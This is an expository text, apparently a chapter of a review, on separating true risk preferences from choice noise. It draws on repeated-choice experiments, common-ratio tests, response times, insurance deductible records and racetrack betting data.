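Repeated choices also led to a dispute about whether researchers should analyse proportions. It began with Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, which used gambles whose prizes rose slightly as their chances of winning fell. Some people tended to pick the larger prize when two gambles were close, but the better chance when they were far apart, so their choices seemed to form a cycle. Tversky tested for this by checking whether a person chose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each more than half the time.

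Such a cycle doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular. If a person has the ranking abc a third of the time, bca a third of the time and cab otherwise, each of the three majorities is two thirds, yet every ranking is transitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore tested a weaker condition:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

If preferences are transitive, anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. So if 80% of people prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, at least 60% must have both preferences and therefore prefer a to c. With up to five options, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choice proportions whenever all inequalities of this kind hold. Regenwetter and colleagues updated Tversky's gambles, asked people to choose 20 times from each pair, and found very little evidence against such mixtures.

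Michael Birnbaum replied that the proportions leave out the patterns that matter. Suppose that in half of the rounds a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other half all three preferences are reversed. Every proportion is then one half and the inequalities hold, but the person's preferences are circular in every round. In Fishburn's example, too, different combinations of preferences produced identical shares.

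Birnbaum preferred to count whole patterns of answers and to present each choice twice within a block of questions. He assumed that a person's true preferences stay fixed throughout a block, so disagreements between the two answers to the same choice measure error. With a 10% error rate on each choice, someone who truly ranks a above b above c will give a circular pattern about 9% of the time, but the same circular pattern twice in a block less than 1% of the time. Someone whose true preferences are circular will give their true pattern both times in 53% of blocks. Repeated cycles are therefore much better evidence of intransitivity than single ones.

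The two sides also disagreed about whether a person's answers are independent of each other. The statistical tests that Regenwetter and colleagues used assume they are, but Birnbaum argued that people keep a preference for a while and then change it. Regenwetter and other colleagues responded in 2013 that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and that the results did not replicate within participants.

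Birnbaum's logical point about proportions is correct regardless of how one judges those tests, but it doesn't show that many people have circular preferences. Whether choices are independent also affects the moment calculation. Someone who takes the safe option in ten rounds and then the gamble in the next ten has about the same proportion of safe choices as someone who tosses a coin each time, though the first person may have changed their mind once and never made an error.

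### The common-ratio effect with noise

In one version of the common-ratio test, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered a choice between a sure 3,000 (A) and an 80% chance of 4,000 (B), and another between a 25% chance of 3,000 (C) and a 20% chance of 4,000 (D). The second choice has the same prizes as the first, but both chances of winning are divided by four. Random expected utility predicts that the same share of people will choose A as choose C, however risk aversion is distributed, because it satisfies the Linearity axiom. But 80% chose A and only 35% chose C.

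Additive noise predicts different shares for A and C even when everyone obeys expected utility. Dividing the chances of winning by four divides the gap in expected utility by four, while the errors stay the same size, so people make more mistakes. If everyone has the same utility function and the logit formula gives A a share of 80%, it gives C a share of 59%. Noise could explain some of the fall, but in a population with one utility function it can only move the share towards one half, not below it.

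A mixed population is less constrained. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that choice shares reveal little about preferences without strong assumptions about noise. In an appendix to a 2022 draft, McGranaghan and colleagues give an example in which nobody's preferences violate expected utility. Two thirds of people prefer A and C, and one third prefer B and D. If the first group always chooses A but picks at random between C and D, and the second group makes no errors, A gets two thirds of the choices and C gets one third.

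The appendix also shows how much noise alone can explain. If each group is at least as error-prone in the scaled-down choice as in the original, C's share can't fall below half of A's. Kahneman and Tversky's 35% is below this limit of 40%, but with only 95 participants, sampling error could explain the difference. If noise can affect the two groups differently, the limit drops to 30%.

### Asking for valuations instead

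McGranaghan and colleagues propose instead asking people for two sums of money. The first is the sure sum that a person finds as good as, say, an 80% chance of 4,000. The second is the prize for which a 25% chance of winning is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, while someone with a real preference for the common-ratio pattern gives a higher second sum. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic difference between the two sums. The same participants also made paired choices, which showed how noise can create the common-ratio pattern among people whose valuations show no sign of it.

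Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations are sensitive to noise too. Suppose someone with the utility function √x values an 80% chance of $30, and the scaled-down task multiplies the probabilities by 0.4. Without noise, both answers would be $19.20. If an error of +1 or −1 in utility is equally likely in each task, the average answers become $20.20 and $25.45. The errors average to zero in utility but raise the average dollar answer, and the lower probabilities in the scaled-down task magnify this effect.

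This bias creates a false common-ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. They had already noted its direction in their appendix. But the bias reverses if people make much smaller errors in the scaled-down task. With errors of ±0.2 there, the second average falls to $19.45, below the first. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that expected utility is consistent with any pair of average valuations, given enough freedom to choose the curvature of utility and the size of the errors.

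Counting how often the second sum is larger than the first avoids averages. This should happen half the time if the errors are jointly symmetric, but correlated errors can change that share even when each error is symmetric on its own. Suppose the errors in the first and second valuations are equally likely to be 0 and −$1, $1 and 0, or −$1 and $1. The first sum is then larger two thirds of the time. It is hard to see why real errors would follow such a pattern, so this objection seems weaker than the one about averages.

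### A test based on majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test of paired choices. It counts a common-ratio effect only when at least half of people choose A and at least half choose D, with a strict majority in one of the two cases. Noise that only pulls shares towards one half can't produce this result. They applied the test to 143 experiments from a survey by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann and to the choices collected by McGranaghan and colleagues.

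| Experiments | Common-ratio effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 143 surveyed experiments | 41% | 7% |
| McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) | 10% | 10% |

The surveyed experiments show a clear asymmetry, although 41% is well below the 78% that the survey found with a looser criterion. In the 2024 data, the effect is no more common than its reverse.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of lotteries. Earlier experimenters usually set the sure sum between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff, where the effect is easiest to find, while McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what an error-free person who weights probabilities unevenly would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% produced the effect, all with a sure sum between 80% and 120% of the gamble's average payoff.

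That figure matches the 10% in the 2024 data, but the same calculation produced no reverse effects. Sampling error may explain some of the reverse effects in the experiment, especially where the shares were close to one half. A population with this kind of probability weighting should still show the effect more often than its reverse.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also point out that allowing for every possible kind of noise makes expected utility almost impossible to reject. They simulated 10,000 experiments, with 100 noisy choices in each task, for a person with strongly uneven probability weighting. The majority test rejected expected utility in 9,727 of the experiments. A test that accepted any result compatible with the general noise in McGranaghan and colleagues' appendix rejected it in three.

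But the majority test can also mislead when people differ in risk aversion. Suppose A is a sure $40, B is an even chance of $100 or nothing, and C and D again offer the same prizes with a quarter of the chance of winning. Suppose also that 60% of people have CRRA utility with ω = 0.3 and the rest are risk neutral. The first group slightly prefers A, while the second strongly prefers B. With utility scaled so that u($100) = 1 and the same logit noise for everyone (λ = 150), 59% choose A but only 45% choose C. This pattern would count as a common-ratio effect under the majority test, although everyone's underlying preferences obey expected utility.

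The majority changes because the people who prefer A and C start making errors in the scaled-down choice, while those who prefer B and D make few because their preferences are strong. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that population data are useful here only to the extent that people share some preferences. With additive noise, their test is more convincing when applied to one person's repeated choices than to a mixed population.

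McGranaghan and colleagues have since revised their view somewhat. In a Caltech seminar abstract for their follow-up work, they reported small but significant common-ratio preferences over a wider set of lotteries. They also reported that people violate betweenness by preferring mixtures, which fits the demand for coin tosses. In the 2026 version, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, they conclude that no prominent model explains the patterns they found. If they are right, the uniqueness theorem for disappointment aversion may not apply to these people, because disappointment aversion satisfies betweenness.

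### What response times add

Testing each person separately avoids mixing populations, but someone who prefers y may still choose x in a clear majority of trials if their errors are lopsided, with many small ones in favour of x and a few large ones in favour of y. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that response times can rule this out, provided people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options.

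Let v be the perceived utility of x minus that of y in a given round, including error. The person chooses x when v is positive, and chooses faster the further v is from zero. Suppose that, for every time limit t, the person makes at least as many choices of x as of y within that limit:

P(x) × F(t given x) ≥ P(y) × F(t given y)

where F is the share of choices of that option made by time t. Large positive values of v must then be at least as common as equally large negative ones, whatever size one considers, so the average of v can't be negative. If the errors average zero, the average of v is the true utility difference, and the person does not prefer y. This argument doesn't need the errors to be symmetric or to follow any particular distribution.

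Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied this condition in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* to 115 students in Zurich, who faced each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times. On the 12 pairs used in the main tests, the students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once. But 42% is still far higher than it would be if everyone chose at random with probabilities near one half.

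The condition revealed a preference in about 89% of cases. One student chose the riskier option in 6 of 11 rounds, but the response times did not satisfy the condition, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues drew no conclusion from this majority. The table covers the students whose preferences were revealed in both halves of a common-ratio test. In one half of one such test, students chose between a sure 16 Swiss francs and an 80% chance of 21. In the other half, the chances of winning were divided by four, to 25% and 20%.

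| Test | Students | Prefer the gamble to a sure sum | Prefer the riskier scaled-down gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94 | 9% | 61% |
| Second | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| Third | 97 | 14% | 52% |

Neither the omitted students nor random expected utility can explain differences this large. Even if each student's ω fluctuates, dividing the chances of winning by four divides v by four in every round, which cannot change the sign of its average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also tested the common-consequence effect, in which both options lose the same chance of the same prize. One test removed an 80% chance of 17 francs from both options, which turned a choice between a sure 17 and a lottery with a 15% chance of 23 and an 80% chance of 17 into a choice between a 20% chance of 17 and a 15% chance of 23. They found the effect in two of three tests, with smaller differences of about 15 and 18 percentage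 points.

The common-ratio results are good evidence that many people really do violate expected utility, at least for lotteries like these. All three tests used a few prizes chosen to reveal the effect, so they don't contradict the finding that the effect is rare across a wider range of prizes.

Deliberate mixing is a more serious problem for the method. If someone has decided to alternate between two lotteries, a fast answer may only mean that they remember the plan. Agranov and Ortoleva observed this in consecutive repetitions, where people took a long time over the first answer and gave the next two almost immediately. The Zurich experiment put at least two other choices between repetitions, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

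### Different tastes and logit errors together

When repeated choices are unavailable, a mixed logit model can allow for both sources of randomness. Each person has their own tastes and also makes logit errors. Researchers usually assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, such as a normal distribution. Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved that this isn't necessary in principle. Their conditions include:

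- Utility is a sum of the options' characteristics, each multiplied by a personal coefficient.
- The characteristics vary continuously, at least over a small range, and independently of people's tastes.
- The errors have the logit distribution and are independent of tastes.
- The moments of the taste distribution determine it, as they do if the coefficients are bounded.

For lotteries over fixed prizes, the characteristics are the probabilities and the coefficients are the utilities of the prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with utilities 0, u and 1, and that each person has their own u and their own precision λ. Offer people a lottery or an improved version that moves a probability s away from $0, sending a fraction r of it to $50 and the rest to $100. If z = λ(1 − r + ru), the share choosing the improvement is, for small s,

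½ + s E[z]/4 − s³ E[z³]/48 + s⁵ E[z⁵]/480 − …

where E is the average across people. The way the share bends as s grows reveals the averages of z, z³, z⁵ and so on. Since z is positive for anyone who likes money, these determine its whole distribution if z is bounded. Repeating this for different values of r gives the joint distribution of u and λ, so a single choice from each person is enough to separate differences in utility from differences in noise.

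In this example, all the information comes from people who turn down an improvement, which nobody would do in a random-parameter model without trembles. The logit formula is least convincing for such choices. A researcher could instead use changes that are not clear improvements, but the conclusion would still depend on errors having exactly the logit distribution.

Small changes also reveal very little in practice, although the theorem guarantees that they would be enough with unlimited data. If everyone in one population has z = 5, while half of another have z = 2 and half have z = 8, moving ten percentage points of probability gives shares of 62.2% in the first and 62.0% in the second. Moving 40 points gives 88% and 83%, a difference large enough to detect with a few hundred choices.

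### Recording which choices go together

Another approach is to record who made which choices. Lin notes that Dutta and co-authors (2026) use a new kind of data, called random binary choice paths, and prove that it identifies the distribution of preferences. Linking each person's choices would also separate Fishburn's two populations, though noise complicates the inference.

Without errors, half of the first population chooses a over b and c over d, and nobody in the second does. If everyone chooses against their preference 20% of the time, these figures become 34% and 16%, so the populations are still easy to distinguish.

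But a researcher who doesn't know the error rate can't infer the mixture from the 34%. That figure could come from the first population with a 20% error rate, or from an error-free population in which 68% of people have the first population's preferences and 32% have the second's. Asking each question twice distinguishes these explanations, because 32% of people would change their answer to a given question with a 20% error rate, while nobody would in the error-free population.

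## Evidence from insurance and betting markets

People who buy insurance or bet on horses risk their own money, but the records usually contain only one or a few choices per person. Experimenters tell participants the probabilities and decide which lotteries they see, whereas the records don't show what chance of a loss a buyer had in mind or which contracts the buyer looked at. Either gap can make people seem more or less risk averse than they are.

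*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) discusses studies of individual records separately from studies of market totals. Insurance files link each choice to a person and that person's later claims. Racetrack odds show only how much money bettors put on each horse, so inferring a distribution of risk attitudes from them requires stronger assumptions.

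### One deductible, two unknowns

A deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. The regular deductible averaged about $413. For an extra $54 a year, a customer could lower it to $249 and so save $164 on each claim, and 18% did. (The paper's introduction puts the saving at $182, but its average deductibles and exchange rate give $164.)

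A risk-neutral driver should pay the $54 only if they expect more than 0.33 claims a year. The average was 0.245, so the typical customer would have paid $54 to save about $40. A risk-averse driver might still do so. If λ is the number of claims a driver expects per year, w is wealth and Δp is the extra premium, the driver is indifferent when

Δp × u′(w) = λ × [u(w − low deductible) − u(w − regular deductible)]

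The left side is the utility cost of the extra premium and the right side is the expected gain from the lower deductible. Approximating u by a quadratic curve around current wealth gives a cut-off for absolute risk aversion, r = −u″/u′:

r* = [Δp/(λΔd) − 1] / d̄

where Δd is the difference between the two deductibles and d̄ is their average. Drivers with r above r* take the low deductible. The table gives the cut-off for the average menu, and translates it into the largest loss that a person with this r would risk for an even chance of winning $100.

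| Expected claims per year | Cut-off r* (per dollar) | Loss risked to win $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0037 | $72 |
| 0.20 | 0.0020 | $83 |
| 0.245 | 0.0011 | $90 |
| 0.30 | 0.0003 | $97 |

A cautious person who rarely has accidents and a nearly risk-neutral person who often has them can both choose the low deductible, so the share of customers who choose it doesn't show how many there are of each type.

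### What the claims records add

Cohen and Einav used the claims to estimate how λ varies across drivers. They assumed that each driver's claims follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a steady rate. If every driver had the same rate, the variance of the number of claims would equal its average. Among the 77,071 policies that lasted at least 0.9 years, the average was 0.227 and the variance 0.244. The difference, 0.017, is the variance of λ across drivers, so the standard deviation of λ is about 0.13.

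Once the distribution of λ is known, the deductible choices can reveal the distribution of r. It helped that the company capped the regular deductible and changed the cap several times, so similar drivers who joined at different times faced different cut-offs.

The claims also show that differences in claim risk alone can't explain who bought the low deductible. Suppose everyone were risk neutral and knew their own λ, and λ followed a gamma distribution with the mean and variance above. Nearly a fifth of drivers would then have a λ above 0.33 and buy the low deductible, which is close to the actual share. These buyers would average about 0.44 claims a year, but the actual buyers averaged 0.309, compared with 0.232 for drivers with the regular deductible. Many buyers must have had a λ below 0.33 and some other reason to buy, such as risk aversion.

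By the same reasoning, many drivers with high claim rates must have turned down the low deductible. Cohen and Einav's main model cannot easily fit these choices because it assumes that everyone is at least slightly risk averse and knows their own λ. It estimates the standard deviation of λ at only 0.048, probably because it can fit the choices only by making high claim rates rare. In another version, where drivers learn about their λ only from their past claims, the standard deviation rises to 0.084 and the average r falls from 0.0067 to 0.0042.

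### The mean and the median

Cohen and Einav assumed that r is lognormally distributed, so that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Their main estimates are:

| Position in the population | r (per dollar) | Loss risked to win $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.000026 | $99.74 |
| 75th percentile | 0.00029 | $97.14 |
| 90th percentile | 0.0027 | $78.34 |
| Mean | 0.0067 | $56.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0099 | $49.37 |

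The mean r is about 250 times the median. A model of one representative driver with the mean r would describe someone more cautious than nine in ten customers.

Part of this gap comes from the lognormal shape. Most of the cut-offs are far above 0.000026, so the choices show that the median driver is not very risk averse, but they do not show that this driver is almost exactly risk neutral. A driver with an average claim rate who turns down the low deductible reveals only that they would risk at least about $90 to win $100. As with the Holt and Laury list, the choices also set no upper limit on the mean, because buyers of the low deductible could have any r above their cut-offs.

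Cohen and Einav calculated a lower limit for the mean of r without assuming that r is lognormal. They treated everyone with the regular deductible as risk neutral and gave each buyer of the low deductible the smallest r that could explain the purchase. The resulting mean was about 0.0013, a fifth of the main estimate. Someone with this r would risk $88.50 to win $100. Even under this extreme assumption, part of the population is substantially risk averse.

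Using CARA utility instead of the quadratic approximation cuts mean r roughly in half, to 0.0031. Under CARA, people are prudent, meaning that a given increase in risk bothers them more when they are already worse off. This gives them an extra reason to insure, so a lower r can explain the same purchase. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured prudence directly in an experiment with 658 adolescents and found that prudence and temperance, a dislike of adding one risk to another, were strongly related to health, addictive behaviour and financial decisions. Ignoring these traits could give misleading conclusions about how risk aversion relates to behaviour.

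Accidents may also take up drivers' time or make them pay for a hire car, and the insurance records don't include these losses. If these extra losses averaged as much as the deductible, every estimate of r would be twice as high as it should be.

The estimated correlation between risk and risk aversion is even more fragile. In the main model, the correlation between the unexplained parts of log λ and log r was 0.84. When Cohen and Einav replaced the Poisson distribution with one that makes repeated claims much rarer, the correlation became −0.92, while the mean and spread of r hardly changed.

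### Risk aversion or distorted probabilities

A driver who has an average claim rate but believes it is 0.34 will buy the low deductible even without being risk averse. Cohen and Einav analysed only the choice between the low and regular deductibles, so they could not distinguish this driver from a risk-averse one with accurate beliefs.

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues used menus with three or more deductibles to separate the two explanations. They studied 4,170 American households that each chose deductibles for car collisions, other damage to the car, and the home. In their model, a household whose true chance of a claim is μ acts as if that chance were Ω(μ).

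Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and pays $200 for cover with a $1,000 deductible. It would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. Two explanations fit:

- The household is risk neutral but treats the 5% chance as 10%.
- The household takes the 5% at face value and has r = 0.00222.

The risk-neutral household would pay another $25 to lower the deductible again, from $500 to $250, because this reduction is half as large as the first. The risk-averse household would pay only $18.61, because it cares most about avoiding the largest losses.

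Separating r from Ω therefore requires premiums to vary among households with the same claim probability. Variation in claim probabilities then shows how Ω changes with μ. This variation must also be unrelated to households' attitudes. Barseghyan and colleagues point to discounts that affect the premium but not the risk, and to location, which affects both but arguably has little to do with risk aversion.

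They used more than a million annual records each for car and home insurance to predict each household's claim probability. They estimated that households treat a 2% chance of a claim as about 8%, a 5% chance as 11% and a 10% chance as 16%. Allowing for this distortion reduced the estimate of r from 0.0129 to 0.00064.

Based on these estimates, the table shows the most a household would pay to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 if it pays $200 for cover with the $1,000 deductible.

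| Chance of a claim | Risk neutral, no distortion | Distortion and r = 0.00064 | No distortion, r = 0.0129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $57 | $34 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $104 | $131 |

A researcher who saw only households with a 5% chance of a claim could explain their purchases equally well with strong risk aversion or with distorted probabilities. But willingness to pay rises much more steeply with the chance of a claim under risk aversion alone than in the model with distorted probabilities, which fits the data better.

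Gul's disappointment aversion also effectively distorts the claim probability, but it has a similar problem. A β of about 3.4 would raise 2% to 8.3%, as needed, but it would also raise 10% to 33%, about twice the estimate. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore conclude that disappointment aversion alone can't explain the choices.

Letting both r and Ω differ between households barely changed the average distortion. The middle 95% of households had an r between 0.00028 and 0.00507, an 18-fold range. Among Israeli drivers with the same observed characteristics, the corresponding range was more than 200,000-fold. Some of the Israeli spread may therefore reflect differences in how people judge probabilities, although the two studies also differ in country, contracts and other features of their models.

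Households also differed widely in how they distorted claim probabilities, and those with a higher r tended to inflate them less (estimated correlation −0.49). A researcher who attributed all caution to r would mistake much of this variation for differences in the curvature of utility.

The estimates still rely on adding logit noise to expected utility, which is questionable for the reasons given in earlier sections. The noise was large enough to change about half of all deductible choices in simulations. But when Barseghyan and colleagues halved the noise, the distortion became stronger, so noise is unlikely to be its source.

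They also acknowledge that Ω has two possible meanings. A household may know that its risk is 5% but weight it as if it were 11%, or it may believe the risk is 11%. Deductible choices look the same in both cases, but telling customers their true risk would change their choices only in the second case.

### Contracts that buyers never considered

In the Israeli data, customers who joined later were less likely to take the low deductible. Taken literally, the estimates mean that customers who joined in the fifth year had an r about 98% lower than otherwise similar customers who joined in the first. Company executives had a simpler explanation, that sales staff had come to focus on the regular deductible.

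The company also offered a deductible of about $741, which reduced the regular premium by $113. Only about 1% of customers chose this deductible or a higher one. Cohen and Einav left these options out of the analysis, partly because they weren't sure that sales staff regularly mentioned them. This decision greatly affects the results, because if everyone had considered the $741 deductible, an average-risk driver who kept the regular one would have an r between about 0.0007 and 0.0011. Even the lower figure is more than 25 times the estimated median.

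Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, ask what researchers can learn from people's choices without knowing which options they considered. They assume only that everyone considered some minimum number of options, such as two, and let those options depend in any way on the person's risk aversion.

The earlier menu shows how this produces bounds. In that menu, 17% of people took the long shot, 48% took the coin toss and 35% took the sure $5. If everyone considers all three options, these shares give two exact points on the distribution of ω.

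If everyone considered at least two of the three options, each person chose their favourite or second favourite. The long shot is the least attractive option for everyone with ω above 0.185, so the 17% who took it must be below that value. The $5 is the least attractive for everyone below 0.185, so the 35% who took it must be above. The coin toss is nobody's least favourite, so the other 48% could be on either side. The share of people with ω below 0.185 is therefore between 17% and 65%, and the choices do not restrict the distribution any further. If an unknown number of people considered only one option, the choices would not restrict the distribution at all.

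Price differences between buyers narrow such bounds, as does assuming a shape for the distribution. Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to deductibles for car collision insurance. They found that expected utility with low risk aversion could explain the choices, with at least a quarter of households effectively risk neutral. But they inferred that more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles, partly because many chose deductibles that were not optimal for them, and partly because demand did not always respond to price as it should if everyone had considered every option.

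These results suggest another explanation for the choices that the 2013 study attributed to distorted probabilities. A household may pay too much for a low deductible because it exaggerates the chance of a claim, or because it never saw the $1,000 deductible. An insurer could test this by showing every option to a random half of its customers. If distorted probabilities were the whole explanation, those customers should choose no differently from the rest.

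Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, make stronger assumptions and obtain a single distribution instead of bounds. Their approach combines single crossing with enough variation in prices and risks. As a simple illustration, suppose that everyone considers the regular deductible but only a share a also considers the low one, whatever their risk aversion. If F is the distribution of r among people with the same claim rate, then

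share buying the low deductible = a × [1 − F(r*)]

As the extra premium approaches zero, nearly everyone who considers the low deductible buys it, so the share who buy approaches a, the share who consider it. If the share who buy levels off at 60%, then a = 0.6, and a share of 18% at the ordinary price would mean that 30% of people have an r above the cut-off, not 18%. This method wouldn't work if a higher price also made people look harder at their options. It also requires prices low enough to attract everyone who is paying attention, but the Israeli company never charged less than 30 cents for each dollar off the deductible.

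### An experiment that made attention costly

An online experiment gives more direct evidence that limited attention can look like unusual preferences. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people. Participants had to solve a small puzzle, which was hard, medium or easy, to understand the lotteries. The researchers used every possible menu and included a default option that was worse than the alternatives but took no effort to understand.

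Aguiar and colleagues pooled the three levels of difficulty and found that no mixture of stable preferences could explain the choice shares if everyone had considered every option. At medium difficulty, adding an option to a menu sometimes raised the share of people choosing one of the existing options, which cannot happen in a random-preference model. Limited attention can produce this effect if the new option changes which of the existing options people notice.

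The researchers could not reject a model called logit attention, in which people differ in their preferences and consider each possible set of options with a probability that depends on the menu. In this model, the distribution of preferences could stay the same at all three levels of difficulty while attention changed. The estimated share of people who might have chosen a worse option because they hadn't considered them all was:

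| Difficulty of the puzzle | Possibly made a worse choice |
|---|---|
| Hard | 24.07% |
| Medium | 17.34% |
| Easy | 3.76% |

Aguiar and colleagues also could not reject the hypothesis that everyone obeyed expected utility with CRRA, once they allowed for limited attention. The earlier test by Kashaev and Aguiar rejected expected utility but not rank-dependent utility. Its 4,099 choices are exactly a third of the 12,297, and probably come from one difficulty level of the same experiment. The earlier test assumed that people considered the whole menu, so inattention may have contributed to the rejection.

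Logit attention is a flexible model, so failing to reject it is only moderate support. Random assignment still makes the effect of difficulty convincing, because the group's choices changed with the puzzle even though its preferences had no reason to change.

### Preferences from racetrack odds

At many racetracks, the people who backed the winning horse share all the money bet on the race, after the track has taken a cut t. If a horse attracts a share s of the money, a winning $1 bet pays

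(1 − t)/s

The odds show how much people bet on each horse, but not who bet on it. *Identifying Preferences under Risk from Discrete Choices* (Chiappori, Gandhi and colleagues, 2009) showed that market shares and final outcomes can still be enough to recover the distribution of preferences when they differ in one parameter.

In this simplified race, the track takes 18%, close to the usual cut in the American races discussed below. Suppose the horses win with the frequencies in the fourth column over many identical races.

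| Horse | Share of bets | Payment on $1 | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 50% | $1.64 | 54% | $0.89 |
| Second favourite | 30% | $2.73 | 29% | $0.79 |
| Outsider | 20% | $4.10 | 17% | $0.70 |

If bettors were risk neutral and knew these chances, the average payment would be the same for every horse. But the outsider has the lowest average payment, a common pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. One explanation is that some bettors like risk.

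Suppose bettors have CRRA utility over the payment, with losing worth zero. Someone is indifferent between the favourite and the second favourite when

0.54 × 1.64^(1−ω) = 0.29 × 2.73^(1−ω)

which gives ω = −0.22. The cut-off between the second favourite and the outsider is −0.32. Since half the bettors chose the favourite and 20% chose the outsider, half must have ω above −0.22 and 20% must have ω below −0.32. Races with other odds would add more points on the distribution.

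Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, generalise this argument beyond CRRA and expected utility. They prove that the relationship between odds and winning chances determines the preferences of bettors at each position in the population, wherever the races provide data. The proof requires that:

- Bettors differ in a single trait, and more of it always makes longer odds more attractive (single crossing).
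- Everyone bases their bets on the true winning chances, though they may weight them unevenly.
- Everyone bets the same amount.
- The population of bettors has the same distribution of preferences in every race.

To make the last assumption more plausible, Chiappori and colleagues used only weekday races at urban tracks. This left 26,525 races from 2001, with 216,802 horses. They estimated the winning chances and the preferences together by choosing the preferences that made the actual winners most likely.

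The data contain more information about bold bettors than about cautious ones. Anyone more cautious than the people undecided between the top two horses backs the favourite. Since no race had more than 12 horses, the favourite always attracted at least a twelfth of the bets, and usually far more. The choices therefore provide little information about differences among the most cautious bettors.

Chiappori and colleagues compared models using a score that rises with fit and falls by about 10 points for each parameter. The table shows how much higher each model scored than the risk-neutral model.

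| Model | Parameters | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, everyone alike | 2 | 49.9 |
| Expected utility, bettors differ | 3 | 56.7 |
| Distorted probabilities only, everyone alike | 2 | 29.7 |
| Rank-dependent utility, everyone alike | 2 | 61.2 |
| General non-expected utility, everyone alike | 1 | 73.1 |

Letting bettors differ improved the expected utility model only slightly and didn't improve the score of the most general model. These results don't show that bettors are alike, because the differences between models are tiny compared with the uncertainty about who wins a race. Even the best model raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.1%. The score's penalty also counts only the parameters in the final models, not the thousands of versions that the researchers tried.

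They did find clear evidence against CARA and CRRA. Under either, a bettor is always risk averse or always risk loving, but the estimated preferences often switched between the two as the odds changed.

In the best expected-utility model that lets bettors differ, more than half of the bettors who were indifferent between two horses violated single crossing. The model therefore does not order bettors consistently from cautious to bold, so its estimated distribution of risk attitudes is not trustworthy. Chiappori and colleagues suggest that expected utility may be wrong, or that bettors may differ in more than one trait.

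### Bettors who disagree about the horses

Differing beliefs could also explain the odds in the three-horse race, even if nobody likes risk. Suppose all bettors are risk neutral and fall into three groups:

| Share of bettors | Believed chances: favourite, second favourite, outsider | Bet on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54%, 29%, 17% | Favourite |
| 30% | 45%, 40%, 15% | Second favourite |
| 20% | 45%, 25%, 30% | Outsider |

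Each group bets on the horse it believes has the highest average payment. The shares, the odds and the true winning chances are the same as before, but now only half the bettors know those chances. A researcher who assumed that all the bettors knew them would wrongly conclude that at least half liked risk.

Economists have proposed explanations of this kind for real races. Chiappori and colleagues note that Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015) fitted a model in which bettors are risk neutral and about 70% have correct beliefs, while the rest have noisier ones. The single-trait model can be tested across many races because it implies that a horse's winning chance depends only on its own odds, the odds and winning chance of the next more popular horse, and the share of bets on all the more popular horses. A population with mixed beliefs need not follow this rule, but if it does, odds and results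 alone can't rule out the risk-loving explanation.

Publishing the true winning chances could distinguish the two populations. If everyone believed them, the risk-neutral bettors would move their money until the shares were 54%, 29% and 17%. The risk-loving bettors already knew the chances, so their bets would not change.
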